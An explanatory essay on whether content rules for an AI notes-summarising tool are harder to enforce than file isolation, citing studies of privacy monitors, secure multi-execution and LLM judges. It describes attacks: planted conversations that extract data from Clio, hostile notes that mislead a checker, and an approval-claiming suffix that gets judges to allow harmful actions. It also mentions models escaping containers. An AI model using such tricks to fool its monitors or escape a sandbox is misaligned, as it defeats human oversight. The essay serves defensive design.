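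Anthropic commissioned an outside audit of Clio and reported in August 2026 that the auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations. They also tested a similar system that uses differential privacy, and found that only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% for Clio. The test used ε = 25, a setting so weak that it formally allows one conversation to make a given result about 72 billion times more likely.

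Clio groups conversations, which gives it some protection that the notes tool wouldn't have. A description of 50 conversations usually leaves out most of what any one person wrote, while a summary of a single note is based on that note alone.

A summariser can also leave names in its summaries. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested Clio's prompts with ambiguous names, which a model may not recognise as a person's. "Harlow", for instance, could be a surname, a town or a project. These names appeared in summaries four times as often when the text also contained harmless wording that resembled an instruction.

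In tests by Hughes and colleagues on medical and legal documents, models protected privacy better when they wrote the summary first and then removed personal details from it. Showing commercial models examples of good privacy-preserving summaries made their summaries better written, but the summaries also revealed more private information.

### Checking a summary before release

The company can add a check between the summariser and the agent. The cheapest check is a pattern filter, but it misses details that depend on meaning. In Hughes and colleagues' study, Presidio did not flag "she" and "his", which gave away a patient's gender. GPT-4o, which the researchers also used to look for leaks, missed these too.

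Results for monitor models vary widely. Duddu and He's monitor caught between 75% and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and the model it was checking. Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's privacy check 163 group descriptions from which their attack had confidently extracted a disease. The check rated all of them acceptable and gave more than half the top score. Replacing the checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no difference.

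This is probably because the monitors had different jobs. Duddu and He's monitor was given the details to protect and only had to recognise them. Clio's check had to determine from the description alone whether it might identify somebody. Its reasoning was that the text contained no names and that age, gender and common symptoms were generic. Each of these details may be harmless alone, but together they can identify a person to somebody who already knows a little about that person.

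The company should therefore give its monitor a specific list of things to look for, such as login details, health information and clients' phone numbers, instead of asking it whether a summary is safe. The monitor will still miss whatever the list leaves out. A hostile note may also get the summariser to include text that misleads the monitor.

People notice some things that both filters and models miss. Hughes and colleagues had two people compare 100 medical and legal documents with summaries by two of the better models, while a third person settled disagreements. In 95 cases, neither summary contained personal details from the document, and in the other five, one of the models had left something in. The reviewers mostly agreed, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed partly about what counts as private. One reviewer objected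 to a summary that mentioned the illnesses of a patient's parents, because it could help somebody identify the family.

The doctors in the same study revealed only gender in their own summaries, always through pronouns. They did so in 4% of the places where it could leak, compared with 8% for GPT-4o and 26% for Llama 3.3 70B. Medical summaries are a favourable test for human summarisers, because doctors handle confidential records every day and these doctors had written guidelines to follow.

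People would probably review summaries less carefully at work than in a study. Willison warned in 2023 that users who have to approve every action soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The reviewer also needs permission to read the original notes, or the check would expose them to someone who shouldn't see them. Ben is the natural reviewer for the agent's summary of his notes, and he would recognise the billing password at once. But if he has to check each summary against his notes before the agent may use it, the tool saves him very little time.

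## Is content policy harder than isolation? The argument and its objections

The company can enforce the read clause with one read-only mount. For the return clause, it has to settle for a program that copies approved lines, a model limited to a few fixed answers, or a summariser whose work somebody checks. This suggests that content policy is harder to enforce than isolation in general. The argument for that claim has four premises:

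1. Isolation decides over a small, fixed set of operations, while a content policy has to interpret data.
2. A monitor can check isolation by watching a single run, while a limit on what outputs reveal compares runs that could have happened.
3. Somebody has to state how much the tool may release, and no general rule supplies the answer.
4. Anything that judges the meaning of a text has to read it, and the text can mislead the judge.

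"Harder" here means that ordinary code can't decide every case correctly, not that the work takes longer. Engineers have spent years on hypervisors, while anyone can write a list of banned words in an afternoon.

### Operations and meanings

When the notes tool opens a file, the kernel compares a path and an operation with a list. Its answer is the same whether the note is in English, in French or encrypted. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows where this kind of check stops working. An assistant that sends email and makes payments has three rules:

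- Transfers to any one recipient must stay within a daily cap.
- Once the user withdraws the assistant's access, it may send nothing more.
- It may not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.

Code can apply the first rule with a running total for each recipient and the second with a single flag. The third depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide. Ray proves that a gate that always received the correct answer could enforce the third rule as exactly as the other two. The gate itself is easy to build, so all the difficulty is in judging the text.

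An obvious objection is that programs already check content mechanically, for example when they validate formats or search for banned strings. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) confirm in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a program can enforce a list of banned phrases with no misses or false alarms by reading the output once from start to end.

But the mechanical rule is weaker than the one the company had in mind, and how much this matters depends on what the weaker rule guarantees. A search for the billing password misses the password written backwards, so an output that passes may still reveal all of it. A check that the output is one of four statuses limits the leak to 2 bits. The objection therefore succeeds for closed formats, where the mechanical rule gives the company most of the secrecy it wanted, but fails for banned strings.

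A closed format can be dangerous because of what it leaves out. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking more text isn't automatically safer, because the blocked text may include a warning somebody needs, such as a note that the smoke alarm in the Harlow office is broken.

### One run and two runs

The second premise depends on a theorem about monitors. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) covers every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule. Operating system kernels, firewalls and reference monitors all work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do next or would have done with different input.

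Schneider shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if each run can be judged by itself and every violation happens at a definite step, after which nothing can undo it. Such rules are called safety properties. The read clause is one, since the violation is the step in which the tool tries to open a file outside /srv/notes. "Send nothing after reading a file" is another, and to enforce it the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

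A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, because the clock keeps running after the monitor stops the program. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, gives a more precise account, which also requires that the monitor be able to compute whether a step is forbidden.

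A limit on what outputs reveal isn't a safety property. The coded sentence about the team's progress shows why. Here an honest tool and a leaking tool each read two directories that differ only in the billing password:

| | Password begins with a letter | Password begins with a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tool | "The team made good progress this week" | "The team made good progress this week" |
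| Leaking tool | "The team made good progress this week" | "The team made steady progress this week" |

When the password begins with a letter, both tools return the same sentence, so a monitor that checks only that run has to allow both or block both. Yet only one of the tools leaks, because its output would have been different if the password had not begun with a letter.

Watching the tools' internal steps as well doesn't help, because an honest tool might also look at the password's first character, perhaps to recognise a password and leave it out, and then write the same sentence in either case.

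Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give rules of this kind an exact form. Let T be the set of all runs that a tool can produce. An ordinary rule is a set P of permitted runs, and the tool obeys it if every one of its runs is permitted:

T ⊆ P

A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted sets of runs. The tool obeys it if its behaviour as a whole is one of those sets:

T ∈ H

The two runs in the bottom row of the table together prove the leaking tool's violation, but neither run is enough alone. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if k runs are always enough to expose a violation. The read clause is 1-safety, and noninterference is 2-safety at least for deterministic tools that always finish.

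They also prove that anyone who can check ordinary safety properties can check k-safety too, by treating k copies of the program as one larger program. To check the notes tool for noninterference, an analyst would run two copies side by side on different notes and require their outputs to match. This makes the second premise less of an obstacle than it first appears. But the outputs have to match for every pair of directories, and a single 4,000-byte note can have 2³²⁰⁰⁰ different contents. Because testing can find a leak but can't rule one out, the analyst needs a proof about the code.

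Limits on how much information a program leaks are hyperproperties too. A finite set of runs can show that a program has broken a limit on total leakage, such as "less than k bits over any series of experiments", but not a limit on the rate of leakage, because later runs could always bring the rate back within the limit.

If an update only removes some of the runs a tool could produce, the tool still obeys the read clause but may break a secrecy rule. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Changing the program to always output the secret bit only removes possible runs, yet the new version reveals the secret every time. Turning off the randomness in a summariser could have a similar effect, so the company would have to check the summariser again even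 after a change that looks harmless.

A monitor can still limit leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than the one the company needs. Schneider notes that all monitors that claim to prevent information flow work this way. A closed format is one such rule. The checker looks at one output at a time, and the 2-bit limit then holds across all the runs the tool could produce.

### Running the tool twice

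There is a more direct objection to the second premise, which is that working systems do enforce noninterference. TACIT's compiler, for example, rejects any program that could let protected text out of its wrapper. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference through Secure Multi-execution*, describe a method that doesn't even need to analyse the program. It runs the program once for each level of secrecy. With two levels, private and public, the notes tool would work like this:

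1. The private run reads the real notes. Its output may go to Ben's screen, and the system discards anything it tries to send to the agent.
2. The public run receives an empty text whenever it tries to read a note. Only this run may send output to the agent.

The agent's answer can't depend on the notes, because the run that produced it never had them. This works for a program nobody has inspected, even one an attacker wrote. If the original program didn't leak and finishes normally, each recipient gets the same output as before.

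Neither a code analysis nor a monitor can match that combination. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that systems of this type change what a program does instead of raising an alarm because no method can precisely detect violations of noninterference, either before or while the program runs. It also notes that all known techniques for avoiding false alarms run the program several times.

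The method's overhead is moderate. Devriese and Piessens tested it with JavaScript benchmarks on a dual-core computer. Running the two copies one after the other roughly doubled the time in most cases. Running them in parallel took only 2% to 25% longer but used 50% to 100% more memory. One benchmark that spent much of its time waiting for input and output ran faster because the two copies could wait at the same time.

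For the notes tool, though, the result is useless, because the public run has no notes to summarise. Devriese and Piessens have in mind cases such as a web page that accidentally sends private data to a statistics service. Under their method, the service receives a request with blank values, and the page otherwise works as before. That leak is a mistake, whereas the notes tool is meant to release a summary. TACIT's types and secure multi-execution both enforce noninterference, which forbids the release that a summary requires.

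Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* adds a way to release chosen information. The private run can pass a value, such as the word "late" for Harlow, to the public run through a special channel. The public run expects a value at that point whatever the notes contain, so the agent learns the value but learns nothing from the fact that one arrived. The method can also detect attempted leaks by keeping the two runs in step and comparing what each tries to send to the agent. If the messages differ, the secret data has influenced the output.

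This addresses the objection's main weakness, since the tool can now return something useful to the agent. But the mechanism releases only values that somebody has specified. An ordinary summary of the notes would set off the leak detector just as a stolen password would, unless the company had already specified which differences it allows.

### Who decides how much to release

The company can't use any of these methods to decide what the agent may know. Dana's eleven o'clock break is fine to mention in a planning session but may be out of place in an email to a client. The staff need to know about Harlow's delay, but perhaps the client shouldn't hear about it from an assistant. Counting bits doesn't help with this decision, because a single bit can reveal a diagnosis. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues for building enforcement into the architecture of AI systems but accepts that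 this does nothing to make the policy correct.

A fair objection is that companies make these decisions about people every day. A manager tells a new assistant to brief the client on the project and leave out the finances, and this usually works without anyone first writing down a function that maps the notes to the permitted facts.

The comparison shows that the third premise isn't an obstacle in principle, because the owner of the data can decide what to release and often already has. If the company sends its clients a monthly status report with fixed headings, those headings are a release policy that somebody has thought about, and the company can give them to the notes tool.

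Where no such form exists, the comparison is less helpful. The manager's instruction is incomplete, and the assistant fills in the rest. She knows that "the money" includes an unpaid invoice, she asks when she is unsure, and she answers for her mistakes. Ordinary code can't fill in what the instruction leaves out, so the company has to do it in advance or let a language model do it while the tool runs.

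Isolation also requires a decision, since somebody had to choose /srv/notes, so content policy differs from it in degree. The difference is very large, though. Isolation took a single decision about a directory, and people had already sorted their files into directories for their own reasons, whereas nobody has sorted the sentences inside the notes.

Amer and colleagues suggest a more honest way to write rules that depend on meaning. The owner replaces a requirement that the system never reveal something with a statement of how many errors are acceptable, in what kind of use, against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the failures. The company's rule might become "at most one in a thousand summaries of ordinary notes may contain a login detail, and the office manager checks a sample every month". The company can test that rule, but it covers only ordinary notes. Notes written by an attacker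 would need a separate limit.

### A judge that can only answer yes or no

If the company leaves some of the decision to a model, that model has to read the text, and the text can influence its decision. For example, a summary that a model checks for private information may contain an instruction addressed to that model. The kernel doesn't have this weakness because it controls access to the notes without interpreting their contents.

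The natural reply is to give this judge as little power as possible. It needs no tools, and the sandbox can restrict its answer to yes or no. A hijacked judge then can't send email, open files or pass text to the agent.

Restricting the judge's answer to a single word is worth doing, but it doesn't limit what the approved summary can leak. If a hostile sentence gets the judge to approve a summary that contains a 240-bit key, the sandbox releases the whole key. The restriction works well when the answer is the only thing released, as when a model in the sandbox reports whether Harlow is late.

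Ray measured how easily an attacker can get past such a gate. The test took 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo and added the same suffix to each, about 16 tokens claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The judges could only allow or block. For 8 of the 11 judges tested, the share of harmful instructions they allowed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The results for the other three were inconclusive. The instructions were short commands, not summaries of notes, and a judge trained to expect this trick would do better. But Ray used only one suffix, chosen in advance, and a real attacker could try many.

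A stricter judge stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Ray also ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with a small model checking each tool call. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A second, more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks succeeded. Both judges were small models that ran locally, and larger ones would probably offer a better tradeoff.

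Blocking also changes what the agent does next. When Ray repeated 389 of the episodes with and without the strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. An agent will often reword a failed request for a summary and try again, and a later version may get through. A judge's score on a fixed set of summaries is therefore not enough to predict how well it will work, so the company has to test it with the agent running.

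### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers offer a shorter argument that skips the four premises and relies on Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide for every possible notes tool whether it obeys the return clause. Take any computation C, and write a tool that first runs C without returning anything and then returns every note in full. This tool breaks the clause if and only if C finishes. An algorithm that could judge every tool could therefore also decide whether any computation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

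So nobody can write a program that decides, for every possible notes tool, whether it always returns summaries. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, draws the much broader conclusion that the theorem defeats content filters too. But a filter only decides whether to pass on one finished output, so it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. McCann concedes this later in the paper and argues instead that nobody can define "harmful" or "private" exactly in ordinary language. That argument is much better, and it is a version of the first and third premises.

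The appeal to Rice's theorem would also count against isolation. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies it to the rule "This agent only accesses approved APIs", where an API is an interface through which one program uses another. The paper is right that no analysis of code can determine for every agent whether it follows this rule. It is also impossible to determine for every possible tool whether it will ever try to open /srv/payroll. The kernel can enforce isolation without such an analysis, because it refuses the attempt when the tool makes it.

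Amer and colleagues work out what the theorem does imply for filters on a model that can produce any string. A filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden. That algorithm is trivial for a list of banned phrases, but none exists for certain other rules, such as a rule against false statements of arithmetic or one against programs that would do harm when run.

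If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists for any fixed set of forbidden outputs, because a finite table could list the right answer for each output. But nobody could fill in that table, and the staff would disagree about some of the entries. A 200-character field that allows 100 different characters has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible contents, and the right answer for each also depends on the notes. The theorem therefore has little to do with the company's problem.

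The one real difference between the two clauses is whether a gatekeeper can confirm a violation. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who has to approve or reject programs by examining their code before they run. If a program will perform a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can confirm it by running the program in a test until the action happens. If the program never will, no general method can confirm that. For secrecy, no general method can confirm either that a program leaks or that it doesn't. The gatekeeper has to compare what the program publishes for two different secrets. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one report stops, the gatekeeper can't tell whether the program has finished or is only slow.

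A time limit removes this obstacle, but the check then has to run the program for about the whole limit. If the notes tool must answer within 30 seconds, two test runs with different passwords can prove that it leaks. Undecidable behaviour was rare in Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, and only an adversary would produce it on purpose. The company's developers can probably analyse a tool they wrote themselves, so the theorem matters in practice when the tool comes from a stranger.

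### Where isolation has the same problems

The clauses differ less sharply than the four premises suggest. Isolation also fails, and models have escaped from containers that experts configured. Even if isolation is easier to enforce, its failures can do more damage, because a failed sandbox may give the attacker everything on the machine, while a judge's mistake releases one summary.

Isolation also depends on interpretation, but people do the interpreting in advance. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if somebody has identified every way of sending one, including any buried deep in the system. Nobody had treated the package service as a way of sending messages, but OpenAI's models reached the internet through it in July 2026. The rule "read only /srv/notes" also only approximates what the company wants, which is to keep the agent away from secrets. It fails when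 Ben pastes the billing password into a note, just as a string search for the password fails when he misspells it.

The read clause is itself isolation, so only the return clause is in dispute. The company can also use the read clause to do some of what the return clause does. If the staff keep each project's status in a separate directory, /srv/status, the agent can read that directory directly and needs no summary, so the rule can restrict a path instead of content. Someone still has to sort the information and put it in the right place, but no model has to judge anything while the agent works.

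The claim holds only in that isolation rules and content rules go wrong in different ways. Everyone could agree that the Git server should not have opened a repository outside its permitted directory, and a developer could fix the error and test the fix. But there is no bug to fix when reviewers disagree about whether a summary may mention the illnesses of a patient's parents. A better model might predict more accurately what most reviewers would say, but the company would still have to decide whether to allow such mentions.

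### A ranking of rules

The dividing line is therefore between rules that ordinary code can apply and rules that need judgement while the tool is running, not between isolation and content. The table lists the most mechanical rules first, but a high place doesn't mean that a rule protects much, as the search for listed passwords shows. The company's original clause, "return only summaries", belongs near the bottom because it requires both accuracy and discretion but defines neither.

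| Rule | What applies it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read only files in /srv/notes | The kernel | A kernel bug, or a secret saved in the wrong directory |
| Send no email after reading a customer's note | A monitor that records earlier actions | A way of sending that nobody listed |
| Return one of four statuses, once a day | A format checker and a counter | A false status, or a secret small enough to fit in the answer |
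| Return no listed password | A string search | Any rewording, and any password missing from the list |
| Return only the name, status and date lines of each note | A short program that somebody has reviewed | A bug, or a false line in a note |
| Let the output of an unknown tool depend only on approved facts | A type system or secure multi-execution, with a specified release | A release that reveals more than its author expected |
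| Return no health information | A model with a list of what to look for | Indirect hints, and text that misleads the model |
| Return only accurate summaries | A model or person who compares each summary with the notes | Missed errors, and disagreement about which omissions matter |
| Return nothing private | A person who knows both the notes and the reader | Disagreement about what is private |
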